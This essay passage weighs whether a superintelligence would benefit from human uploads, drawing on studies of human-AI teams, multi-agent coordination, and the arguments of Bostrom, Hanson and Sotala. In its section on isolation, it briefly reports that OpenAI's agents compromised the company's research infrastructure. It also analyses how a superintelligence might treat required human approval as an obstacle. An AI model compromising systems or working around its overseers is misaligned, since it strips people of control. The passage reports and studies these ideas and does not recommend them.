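*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where human review did become a bottleneck. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. These are batches of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. The data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The company was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

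The AI's pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This may be partly because the AI's tasks were harder, since they weren't assigned at random.

The company kept up mainly by skipping human review more often. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The people who still reviewed code more often approved it without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, so it doesn't prove that the skipped reviews were worthless. The case does suggest that when slow people delay fast machines, an organisation stops waiting for them wherever it thinks it safely can. A superintelligence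 could likewise stop waiting for its uploads.

At OpenAI, the human steps still seem to be useful. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own. Even so, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those that agents completed successfully in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says its agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks, and do very little of the high-level planning.

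OpenAI was measuring its own systems and used an AI classifier to grade the results, and some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. But when an agent would otherwise have failed, the time a person spends correcting it is not a delay in any useful sense, because the faster alternative is a wrong answer. Amdahl's law is for comparing two ways of getting the same result, so it shows that the human slowed the work only if the machine could have succeeded alone. OpenAI does expect the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck, as the law would predict.

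### A weaker partner with the final say

People can worsen a system's results as well as delay them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means a shift of half the typical spread in performance.

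On average, combinations of humans and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. Working together raised the human's performance by 0.46 when the human was the better partner, but lowered the AI's by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one experiment, for example, people were right 55 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they examined, the human made the final decision, so poor judgement about whether to trust the AI directly affected the result.

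Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better partner, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies show the same pattern.

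The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits the explanation about final decisions. A superintelligence would be the stronger partner, and it would have no obvious reason to let a human mind overrule it.

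Chess has a longer history of such partnerships. Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, introduced matches between computer-assisted players in 1998. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) recounts that teams of people and programs, called centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines at tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The programs were already stronger than any person, but centaur players reported learning where their own judgement was better than their program's.

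The advantage didn't last. At a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a program finished first and the best centaur came third. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult programs, the world championship final that began in 2022 ended with ten joint champions. A poster in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws in that final and no decisive games. In another elite event, the same poster counted 136 draws and one decisive game, decided by a blunder that was not among the engine's top five moves. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but if it is right, human players affected the results in these two events only by overruling the engine.

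Draws may also be common because strong programs play almost perfectly, which leaves nothing for anyone to add. Few other jobs leave so little room for improvement. A human who always accepts the program's move only slows it down, so chess supports the redundancy argument better than the interference argument.

### Minds that do not fit together

Each person's brain stores knowledge in a different pattern of connections. A superintelligence built on other principles would store the same knowledge in another form, so an upload could not share thoughts with it directly. They would need a translator between the two forms, or would have to exchange messages in something like ordinary language.

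*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "coordination tax" on teams of AI agents. An agent that does a whole job alone has everything it has learned available at every step, but agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, and some of it gets lost. More would presumably be lost with an upload, since AI agents built on the same model at least process language in the same way.

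A highly skilled partner can be a poor match for a weaker one. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) paired strong chess engines with much weaker ones in collaborative versions of the game. Engines designed to find nearly perfect moves made inadequate partners because they didn't account for their partners' skill and could choose plans the weaker engines couldn't carry out. Engines built to suit weaker partners did better in teams than a top engine, despite being worse at ordinary chess.

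This suggests that a superintelligence could work with human minds if it adapted to them, but it might then have to choose worse plans than it would on its own. It could limit this problem by building a separate program to deal with the uploads, without changing the rest of its thinking.

Some partnerships hardly need a common language. Shoresh simulated centaurs by pairing Leela, a powerful chess program that learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. A third component chose between their moves, so neither had to understand the other. The simulations showed a high potential for the pair to do better together, and a network that learned to recognise each partner's strengths chose better than a chess expert did. Both partners were programs, and the potential shows only what is possible in principle. But the design would suit a host that wanted an upload's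 suggestions without its thoughts. The two minds would need to work in compatible ways only if they merged more closely.

### The work of coordination

More minds also need more management. Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with four kinds of team, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget equal. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and type of task. On average, teams performed 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results ranged from a gain of 81 per cent to a loss of 70 per cent.

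The biggest gain came in financial analysis. One agent could read the regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. The success rate rose from 35 to 63 per cent. The biggest loss came in planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. A single agent succeeded on 57 per cent of these tasks, while agents working separately succeeded on only 17 per cent.

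By the researchers' measure, teams required between 58 and 515 per cent more work than a single agent. Teams with both a coordinator and direct contact between members required the most. Extra agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there was less left to gain and the team still had to coordinate. The statistical model behind this threshold accounts for little more than a third of the variation in results, so the exact number deserves little weight. The reasoning behind it matters more here, because a superintelligence would be very good at nearly everything without help.

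*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents that build web applications. The title refers to a book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. As agents were added, the computing each one used, measured by the text it processed, fell until there were around eight agents, then rose again.

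Part of the trouble is that the number of connections grows much faster than the number of minds. Eight agents who all talk to one another form 28 pairs, while eight billion uploads would form about 32 billion billion. If each upload reported only to the host, there would be just eight billion connections, and the uploads would not need to know that the others existed. A superintelligence could choose this arrangement and ignore any upload whose report it didn't need.

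Different minds can still be worth managing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for pairs of human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for mixed pairs. A panel of three AIs picked out 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but made only 46 per cent of the human panel's specific criticisms. Another AI of the same sort would therefore add fewer new criticisms than a person would. That could change if designers made AI reviewers more varied, and a superintelligence would be able to do that.

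### Conflicting goals

An upload can have different goals from its host without causing trouble. Many employees do good work for companies whose aims they don't share, partly because someone checks their work and partly because the company pays them. A host would be better able to do both. It could put the same question to several copies of an upload under different conditions and compare the answers. It would also control whether the upload ran and everything it experienced, so rewarding honest answers would take very few resources.

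An untrustworthy helper is worth having only if checking its work takes less effort than doing the job. This is often true when people use AI, because testing a program is easier than writing it, at least until programs arrive faster than anyone can review them. A superintelligence would usually save little effort this way, because it could solve most problems about as easily as it could check a human's solution. If uploaded minds had goals that conflicted with its own, it would therefore have a reason not to ask for their help, but that doesn't mean they would wreck its work.

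Uploads would cause more trouble if they could influence the host without its noticing, or if many of them acted together. Uploads of different people would also disagree with one another, though groups of identical copies might disagree much less. In every case, the conflict would affect the host's work only in proportion to what the uploads can influence.

### How far present evidence reaches

Some of these findings should hold at any level of intelligence. Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so it applies to any system that waits for a slower part. A message that leaves something out loses information, however intelligent its writer. But the best team size of about eight and the threshold of 45 per cent describe particular language models on particular tasks, and there is no reason to expect either to hold after large changes in the technology.

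Most of the evidence on humans comes from living people working at screens, who have limited time and often have authority over the machine. An upload could run faster, restart from a saved copy or be given no authority over the system. The experiments on human–AI teams also measured how well people use AI. A far more capable AI might be much better at knowing when to listen to people, but nobody has measured this. The losses in those experiments are therefore a doubtful guide to how much a superintelligence would lose by consulting uploads.

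OpenAI's interventions show that people still supply something current agents lack on long tasks. A superintelligence would, by definition, lack very little of this kind, so the interventions are an equally doubtful guide to how much it would gain from human minds. They do count against the argument from chess that people are already in the way everywhere.

### Isolation

The main reply to the interference argument is that one process can disrupt another only if the two are coupled, meaning that events in one can affect the other. An upload that no other process waits for, that sends no messages and that cannot touch the host's data may use resources, but it cannot slow or disrupt other processes. The interference argument therefore needs its fourth premise, that the host cannot easily isolate uploads from the work they would disturb.

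Isolation sometimes disrupts work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service in which training ran and brought it back with many more restrictions. It also paused training by trial and reward for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The computing used for this kind of training fell sharply while teams rearranged their work.

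OpenAI, however, was trying to contain systems with strong computer skills, and it wanted them to keep using tools and doing research. A superintelligence that held human uploads would be more skilled than they were, and if it wanted nothing from the uploads, it could isolate them almost completely.

The stored scan is the easiest of the four test cases because nothing is running. Pausing a running upload produces almost the same situation. The host saves the upload's current state and frees the processors, and if the upload later resumes, the person will not have experienced the gap. A host that suddenly needs all its computing power can therefore get it back without deleting anyone.

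An isolated upload that keeps running can affect the host only through the equipment they share. It might draw power or produce heat at a bad time, and a fault in one program might crash another on the same machine. Separate chips and strict limits on resource use would prevent most of these problems.

A host that consults an upload has to depend on it at least briefly, but the host can decide how much to risk. It can ask before it needs the answer, set a deadline, and go ahead without the upload if no answer arrives, so that it loses at most the time it chose to wait. It could also guess the answer and continue, going back only if the guess proves wrong. Modern processors save time this way when they reach a slow step. Guessing works best when the host can predict the upload well.

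These precautions do little when an upload has merged with its host, because the host cannot isolate the upload without ending the merger. The interference argument is therefore strong in this case. But a superintelligence that can choose its own design can easily avoid the problem by not merging with uploads, or by separating from them once they become a hindrance.

It might not have that choice if its makers had required it to get approval from uploads or living people before acting. OpenAI reports that its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. Such decisions can slow the work down, but they also give people a chance to stop it. If a superintelligence's makers had built in a similar rule, the uploads could be a real obstacle to its goals, because their job would be to approve or block its actions.

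## Whether human minds could serve as parts of a larger mind

A superintelligence that chose not to merge with uploads would need other components. Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson both imagine a future in which human minds run as software and compete with other programs for work, but they disagree about how easy it would be to improve on the human mind as a component. Bostrom suspects that whole minds could lose out to combinations of specialised parts, while Hanson thinks they might remain a standard component for a very long time.

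### The mindless outsourcers

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines that some people upload themselves and make many copies, and that researchers learn to isolate modules, the parts of a mind that each do one kind of work, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to modules from other people's minds. The modules might need training before they could communicate. Those that followed a common standard would be more productive because they could work with more partners, and this would push the rest to adopt the standard. If several standards survived, some modules could specialise in translating between them.

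Uploads could then rent abilities instead of keeping their own. An upload could buy time on an arithmetic module to do its accounts, or hire a language module to write a letter. Eventually it might pay an executive module to scan its goals and make its personal decisions. Some uploads would prefer to do things themselves because they enjoyed it, but uploads that outsourced would be more efficient and would outcompete them over time.

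Bostrom worries that an economy like this could have systems far more intricate than any that exist today and still include no conscious being. He compares these systems to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for the humans in them.

He describes this outcome to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing things we value, not to predict it. He also says the scenario could fail if the most efficient bundle of abilities were about the size of a human mind. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, in which case standard parts would hardly work.

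Still, Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Our kind of mind may be the best design only for brains, which cannot copy their parts or send large amounts of data to one another. Software can do both, so there might be "no niche for mental architectures of a human kind". Single modules, vast colonies of them, or minds as complex as ours but with a very different structure might do better.

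For background, Bostrom refers readers to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if people can buy every service they need on the market. Coase answered that using a market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on a contract, so a firm does a job itself when that is cheaper than paying a supplier.

An upload that could outsource its arithmetic would face the same choice. Outsourcing makes sense if the specialist saves more work than it takes to explain the problem, check the answer and fit it into the rest of the upload's thinking. A tax return is easy to explain, but nearly everything the upload knows might be relevant to whether it should trust a business partner, and explaining it all could take longer than making the decision itself.

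In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala takes up Bostrom's scenario and argues that human minds keep their present form only because various constraints hold them there. The essay describes an experiment, begun in 1967, in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The strands no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything else except copy themselves, and the fastest copiers took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. An upload inside a superintelligence might likewise not need hunger or a fear of heights, and a version without them might run on less hardware.

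### Hanson's cells

Hanson uses a different example from biology in *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Large animals consist mostly of small cells, although this is very wasteful. Each cell still has its own barrier against the outside, its own sensors and the equipment to make almost everything it needs, even though it no longer lives alone in a hostile world as its ancestors did.

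Hanson's explanation is that the cell is entrenched. Its thousands of parts have adapted to one another over eons, so a competitor would have to replace them all at once. The design allows a wide range of sizes, and cells in the human body vary in volume by a factor of at least 100,000. But a single cell that could compete with large animals was apparently very hard to evolve, and for half a billion years large animals have been made of small cells instead. A better design for a large body may exist, but finding it could take nearly as long a search as finding the cell did.

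The human mind may be entrenched in the same way. Brains could hold only a limited amount of hardware, so evolution couldn't add a new tool for every new job. Instead, it kept changing the old tools and connecting them better. The result is messy by an engineer's standards, because the brain mixes memory with processing and learning with doing, whereas programmers usually keep them separate. But the tools work together very well, and each is useful for many tasks.

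The argument assumes that engineers have separated the mind's software from the brain, so that it can run on the same hardware as its competitors. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, Hanson compares this to writing an emulator that lets an old program run on a new computer. Hanson thinks machines would eventually do everything better and more cheaply if human minds stayed in brains while chips kept improving.

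Another of Hanson's posts, *A Tangled Task Future*, considers which jobs uploaded minds might keep. He calls a task tangled if it belongs to a dense network of tasks that need close coordination. Law, planning, management and settling conflicts are tangled, while monitoring equipment and moving objects are usually less so. Adding up a column of figures uses little of what a whole brain can do, so people automated simple tasks like that first. Hanson expects human-like minds to compete better once the simple tasks run out, and he thinks they may often win the tangled ones. He doesn't expect a future system to consist entirely of such minds, since animals contain bone and blood fluids as well as cells.

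According to Hanson, human minds have two advantages. Other systems, such as tools, contracts and languages, have long adapted to them. Human minds also combine a wide range of abilities far better than almost any software people have written. He expects programs written by other programs to be even less well integrated, because software tends to reflect the structure of the organisation that produces it.

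In Coase's terms, Hanson expects coordination within one mind to remain easier than coordination between specialists, at least for work whose parts are hard to separate. Spiegelman's RNA suggests the opposite, but it had only one task, and most of its original length contributed nothing to that task. A cell's parts depend on one another, so removing one may kill the cell. A human mind probably has some parts it could lose without harm and others that the rest depend on. An uploaded lawyer might work just as well without her interest in gossip, or she might become worse at judging whom to trust.

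### Evolution and engineers

The comparison with cells has a serious weakness. Evolution can't start from scratch, because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, while engineers can spend years on a design that doesn't work yet. When people wanted large things that could lift heavy loads or fly across oceans, they built cranes and aircraft out of metal instead of assembling enormous animals from cells. A crane can lift much more than an elephant, though it can do far fewer things.

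A commenter on Hanson's post also objects that the economy will produce far more over the next hundred years than in all of history, so even a small share of its effort should be enough for new designs to catch up with old ones. The arithmetic seems sound. If an economy had always doubled every 20 years, a century would produce 31 times as much as all the time before it. Growth was much slower for most of history, which lowers the figure, but the century's output would still be many times larger than all earlier output.

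However, the brain was produced by evolution, which tested vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and economic output doesn't include that work. The objection therefore also depends on engineers being able to search for designs much more efficiently than evolution does. This is very plausible, since they can work out why a design failed and keep the parts that worked.

Hanson replies that he is trying to describe the early AI era, when people will be strongly tempted to use existing systems that work, even if nobody can change them much. He allows that these systems' influence may decline in the very long run, but doubts that we can say much about times so distant. The commenter agrees that early builders will want to take as much from biology as they can, but doubts that the comparison with cells helps much in predicting when they will stop. That seems right, because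 animals have kept their cells for half a billion years, which shows how slowly evolution searches, and engineers search differently.

Replacing a mind also makes more sense if there are many copies of it. The search for a better design happens once, but running the old minds takes computing power for as long as the host uses them. The host recovers the cost of the search after

payback time = search cost / (number of uploads × yearly saving per upload)

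Suppose, for illustration, that the search takes as much computing as running a million uploads for a century, and that the replacement needs a thousandth of an upload's computing power.

| Uploads to replace | Time to recover the cost of the search |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 years |
| 1 million | 100 years |
| 8 billion | Less than 5 days |

On these figures, entrenchment could protect a few minds that do a rare job, but not a mind that a host has copied billions of times. This is a difficulty for Hanson, whose *The Age of Em* predicts vast virtual cities of brain emulations. The more emulations there were, the more an economy would gain by finding a better replacement. But the search might fail, and for tangled jobs the host would also have to adapt everything that relied on the old minds.

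### What learned systems change

Hanson mostly compares human minds with software that people write, or that other software writes. He mentions in passing that software might come from some other process, and one such process, the training of large language models, has since been very successful. Engineers choose a network and a training method, but nobody writes the rules inside the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. The result is tangled in much the way Hanson says brains are. The same numbers store the model's knowledge and do its processing, and one model can translate a contract, write a poem and find a fault in a program.

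Engineers built language models without copying a brain or searching for millions of years. This is evidence against Hanson's premise that a well-integrated set of mental tools is too hard to find again. Human minds still helped, because the models learn from text that people wrote. The engineers reused something that already existed, much as Hanson expected, but it was people's writing rather than their minds.

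An upload would also be familiar with the tools and institutions that people built for themselves, but this no longer sets it apart, because a learned model that can read English and operate ordinary software can use them too.

Parts of human mental design might reappear without anyone copying them. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there are often only a few good ways to compress data. Networks biased towards simple solutions may therefore develop similar internal representations, and some of the features they learn form hierarchies like those in the human visual system. If so, some human-like structures could last because they work well, even if no human minds survive.

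Hanson also treats how long evolution searched as a guide to how hard its results are to match. Moravec reasoned similarly that the skills evolution had refined for longest would be the hardest to automate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers this explanation important but inadequate. Basic communication is an old skill, for example, but computers can exchange data much faster than people can.

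The limits of current AI still give Hanson's view of tangled work some support. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (April 2026) cites findings that AI was failing at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects, though the figure may already be out of date. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, reviewing evidence that AI progress had accelerated, also found that models struggled with complex real-world tasks. At OpenAI, people still do most of the high-level planning.

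Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that one reason for the difference is how easily the work can be checked. AI systems can often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to check, although the tasks they can complete nine times out of ten are much shorter. Tangled work is often hard to check. A legal strategy or a reorganisation affects so many other things that nobody may ever know whether another choice would have been better.

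But a superintelligence would by definition do nearly all of this work better than people, so Hanson's argument applies mostly to the period before one exists. It could still apply afterward if people built the superintelligence out of uploads, because the other parts would have adapted to the human ones, which might then be hard to replace.

Hanson presented the emulation scenario again in 2026 in a talk called *The Age of EM*. In an interview for Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says there is still a substantial chance that the first human-level AI will be a brain emulation. He now fears that this future will take longer than he had hoped, which he blames on a failure of cultural evolution. His estimate seems high, since researchers are still working on the brains of flies and mice while language models already do part of AI research.

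### The survival of a design and of a person

Even if human minds became standard parts, most people's minds would probably not be among them. Hanson predicts that emulations would form clans of copies and work for subsistence wages, because copying them would be easy. An employer who could copy the best lawyer would have little reason to hire the second best. Sotala lists our current inability to copy the best workers among the constraints that keep humanity as it is. If a thousand people supplied all the copies a superintelligence needed, only one person in eight million would be represented.

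Those people might not stay the same either. According to an essay from the Institute for Advanced Study, cells changed once they were part of animals. Neurons appeared when animals reached a certain level of complexity. They first improved sensing and movement, and some later began to process information internally, which led to brains. Human red blood cells lose their nuclei as they mature, which leaves more room for the protein that carries oxygen.

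Hanson thinks the networks behind conscious thought and mind-wandering might change least, because they are the most tangled. One of them also handles self-reflection and retrieves long-term memories. Preserving these networks would not be enough for a person to survive as an upload, because a host could keep the machinery for remembering and replace the memories.

The same is true of cells. Their basic design has lasted for billions of years, while an animal's body discards individual cells every day.

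Hanson seems untroubled by this. In the Info-Tech interview, he defines a descendant in Darwinian terms, as something in the future that shares features with us because we caused it to. By this definition, AI systems could be our descendants even if no human survived in them. That may comfort someone who cares about humanity's influence on the future, but it offers much less to someone who hopes to live on inside a superintelligence.

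Bostrom distinguishes two ways that minds could lose a competition with more efficient rivals. They could lose their resources and become extinct, or they could survive without falling in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He thinks even the second outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would take resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. For the people concerned, though, it would be far better than extinction.

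A superintelligence without rivals could avoid both outcomes. Bostrom suggests that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that kept their own abilities. But it would need a reason other than the efficiency of those minds.

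## Hive minds and what happens to the individual

A superintelligence that wanted human minds might want them as a group. A hive mind, in which many minds act as one agent, could be designed in three ways. The members could be copies of one person, who cooperate because they all want the same thing. They could be different people whose brains exchange thoughts over fast connections. Or they could have merged into a single mind with everyone's memories.

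### Copies of one worker

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how copying alone could produce a hive mind, even if its members share no thoughts. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims.

People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, bored or distracted they are, and they do nothing useful while asleep. The owner of an emulation could save its state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came up. When the copy finished, the owner would delete it and use its hardware for a fresh one. For a longer job, the owner could have one copy learn what the job required, save it, and start a new copy from that saved state for each part of the work.

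Shulman thinks running fresh copies of an emulation might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose an emulation works 10 hours a day and averages 60 per cent of its best performance, which is equivalent to six hours of its best work. The same hardware could run fresh copies around the clock and get nearly 24 hours of that work, about four times as much, minus the time needed to brief each copy.

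Deletion also makes experiments possible. A group could teach a subject to a million copies in different ways, keep those that learned best and delete the rest. It could alter the copies' software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the group would build its next generation from the improved copies. Some improvements might work only on one person's brain, so a group that had spent years experimenting on copies of the same person would have a growing lead over newcomers.

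Copies also begin with the same loyalties, which the group can check with psychological tests and staged situations. Experience could change those loyalties later, so Shulman proposes that each copy accept deletion after a limited time and that the group replace it with a fresh copy of the saved original.

Competition would favour groups that accept all this. Like Hanson, Shulman expects employers to keep copying emulations until wages barely cover the rent on their hardware. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computing power, and an emulation that refused deletion might not be able to afford to run. A government could ban the practice, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed it might soon overpower the rest. Such a country might also be more willing to go to war, because it could replace its members with copies even if it lost 90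 per cent of them. People who cared about their own survival would each face a 90 per cent chance of death in such a war.

Some people might agree to live this way. Shulman suggests that an emulation might consider being deleted and replaced with last night's copy no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects. An employer would need only one such person with the right skills.

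However, Shulman compares superorganisms with emulations that want to survive, not with purpose-built AI, and he assumes that emulations can do human work more cheaply than people can. A superintelligence could save, copy and delete other software just as well, and that software need not get tired. A collective doesn't need human members either, since the teams that Kim and colleagues tested consisted entirely of AI agents. Shulman's argument also depends on competition, which a superintelligence without rivals wouldn't face. Even if it built a superorganism out of human minds, that wouldn't protect individuals, because the method depends on deleting them.

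### Joining different brains

A group of copies knows only what one person knew, plus whatever the copies have learned since. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider what different people could gain by connecting their brains. An economist who wants to use a physicist's knowledge normally has to know what to ask. If the two connected their minds, the economist could draw on knowledge he didn't know was relevant, and might notice a link between the subjects that neither would have found alone.

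The two halves of a human brain share information through a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Sotala and Valpola believe that cutting this bundle produces two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and preferences, and that connecting two brains would merge two minds into one. They estimate that this would take a similar number of connections, or at least millions. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand.

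Connecting two brains directly would probably leave them with a single shared focus of attention. A brain seems able to support only one conscious train of thought at a time, because its regions compete over what to represent and the winner suppresses the alternatives. The combined mind would know more than either person but couldn't do two people's thinking at once.

Sotala and Valpola therefore propose an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that follows the same rules as the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The brain and the device would first have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which could take months or years. Memories might then spread into the device, much as they move between regions of the brain. If the brain deteriorated with age, the exocortex could gradually take over until the person existed only there. Two people could also link their exocortices through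 a standard interface, and a well-designed exocortex could run several trains of thought that drew on the same memories.

The proposal assumes that most of the cortex uses variations of one general method, which engineers could copy without studying every region separately. Some evidence supports this. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the region that normally handles sound, it learned to represent what the animals saw. But Sotala and Valpola acknowledge leaving out many practical details, and nobody knows what it would take for a merged mind to stay sane.

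Connecting uploaded minds would not require surgery. If one computer emulated the brains of two men, Albert and Bob, adding a connection between them might be no different from adding one within Albert's brain. The two brains would presumably still have to learn to understand each other's signals.

In *Coalescing Minds*, some people decline to merge to protect their privacy or identity. Sotala had earlier doubted that such people could stay separate for long. His 2009 email to a discussion list, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, gives the example of an airliner's crew. When air traffic control gives the captain a new altitude, the other pilots hear it too and begin adjusting before the captain has finished replying. If the captain misses a word, the co-pilot can supply it. Sotala regards the crew as one system for processing information, and a society as a larger one. He argues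 that the societies that process information fastest should win, so he expects uploads that link their brains to outcompete those that stay separate, but to lose some of their individuality. Copies of one person would have an early advantage, because they could trust one another as they trust themselves, and a way of linking two of them would probably work for all.

But faster sharing isn't always better. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* reviews research showing that groups can do better with fewer connections between members, especially on complex tasks. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated groups of problem-solvers. Mixing members with different abilities always helped. In the long run, though, groups did best when members with similar knowledge stayed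 together, because the whole population then kept a wider range of knowledge. The simulated agents were simple, but the finding makes sense. Fast sharing helps when a pilot needs to know a new altitude, but a scientist may be more original if they haven't heard what everybody else thinks.

### The bandwidth argument

The forum post *Mindmeld* predicts that AI systems will merge if nobody prevents it, because they can communicate so much faster than people. Human speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. AI systems could instead send one another their internal states, the numbers a network computes as it works or uses to store what it has learned. A modern optical fibre can carry 10 terabits a second, about 250 billion times as much as speech. The post acknowledges that this is probably a wild overestimate for communication between AI systems, since the receiver has to process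 what it gets and one network's internal states may mean nothing to another. It considers a rate in the megabits more plausible, and a single megabit a second would still be about 25,000 times faster than speech.

High bandwidth makes a merger possible, but it isn't enough to cause one. Two data centres can copy files to each other while running unrelated programs. They would begin to merge only if messages from each could change the other's memories and goals. Bostrom argues that agents protect their goals, so a superintelligence would probably be selective about which messages could change it.

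People also don't have to lose their individuality when they share thoughts. *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk by Sebo based on joint work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, distinguishes networked minds, which share some mental states directly, from combined minds, which overlap or contain one another. Sebo's example of networked minds is the Hogan twins, conjoined sisters with a bridge of tissue between their brains. He counts them as two minds, even though they report seeing through each other's eyes and thinking each other's thoughts, and can switch between joint and separate control of their limbs.

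An uploaded mind would be a slow member of a fast network. *Mindmeld* quotes a paper by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimate that a person's behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in at least a billion. A host could avoid this bottleneck by reading the upload's simulated neurons directly. But a host that could understand those neurons might not need the upload to keep thinking.

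### What the system would want from a person

amelia (2025), in *Closer to One*, a forum post, argues that a superintelligence would have good reason to help people digitise their minds and then merge with them. It would gain their memories and understand them properly, instead of having to guess from what they chose to reveal. She, or he, also expects a merged being to outcompete anyone who simply made many copies of themselves, because it would combine the specialised knowledge of many people.

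This is a reason to want people's memories, which the superintelligence might be able to get without merging. Sotala and Valpola describe a more limited procedure in which one mind receives another's memories but keeps its own way of thinking. Donors might leave their knowledge in public repositories for others to absorb. A host could take a physicist's knowledge this way without taking on her ambitions, habits or views on how the host should behave.

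Sotala and Valpola don't know whether knowledge can be cleanly separated from values. If it can't, absorbing human memories would be more dangerous for the host, because it would also mean absorbing other people's goals. They also imagine someone building a flawed mind and sending it to join an enemy's collective. A cautious host might prefer to question an upload rather than absorb its memories, or to do without its knowledge.

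Minds with different goals might still merge as a kind of treaty, in which each agrees to pursue the other's goals as well as its own. Once merged, neither can break the agreement. This works best if the goals are easy to combine. Sotala and Valpola suggest that a mind devoted to Finland's economy might readily merge with one devoted to Sweden's. But each side has to bring something the other wants, and most people would have difficulty finding anything to offer a superintelligence.

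Competition among uploads might also weaken the wish to remain an individual. Sotala and Valpola compare merged minds with bacteria, which swap genes and have no use for a fixed genetic identity. If minds that swapped memories as freely did better work, employers would copy them more often. Eventually most minds might hold nearly all the same knowledge and differ only in their ultimate goals. Sotala and Valpola think it might then make more sense to talk about goals than about individuals.

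### Whether a merged person survives

Someone who hopes to live on inside a superintelligence will want to know whether a person who merges with it survives or dies. Shulman's account of superorganisms draws on Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than personal identity. Connectedness includes remembering what one did yesterday, and continuity means overlapping chains of strong connections. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being 8, but she remembers being 60, and at 60 she remembered being 40.

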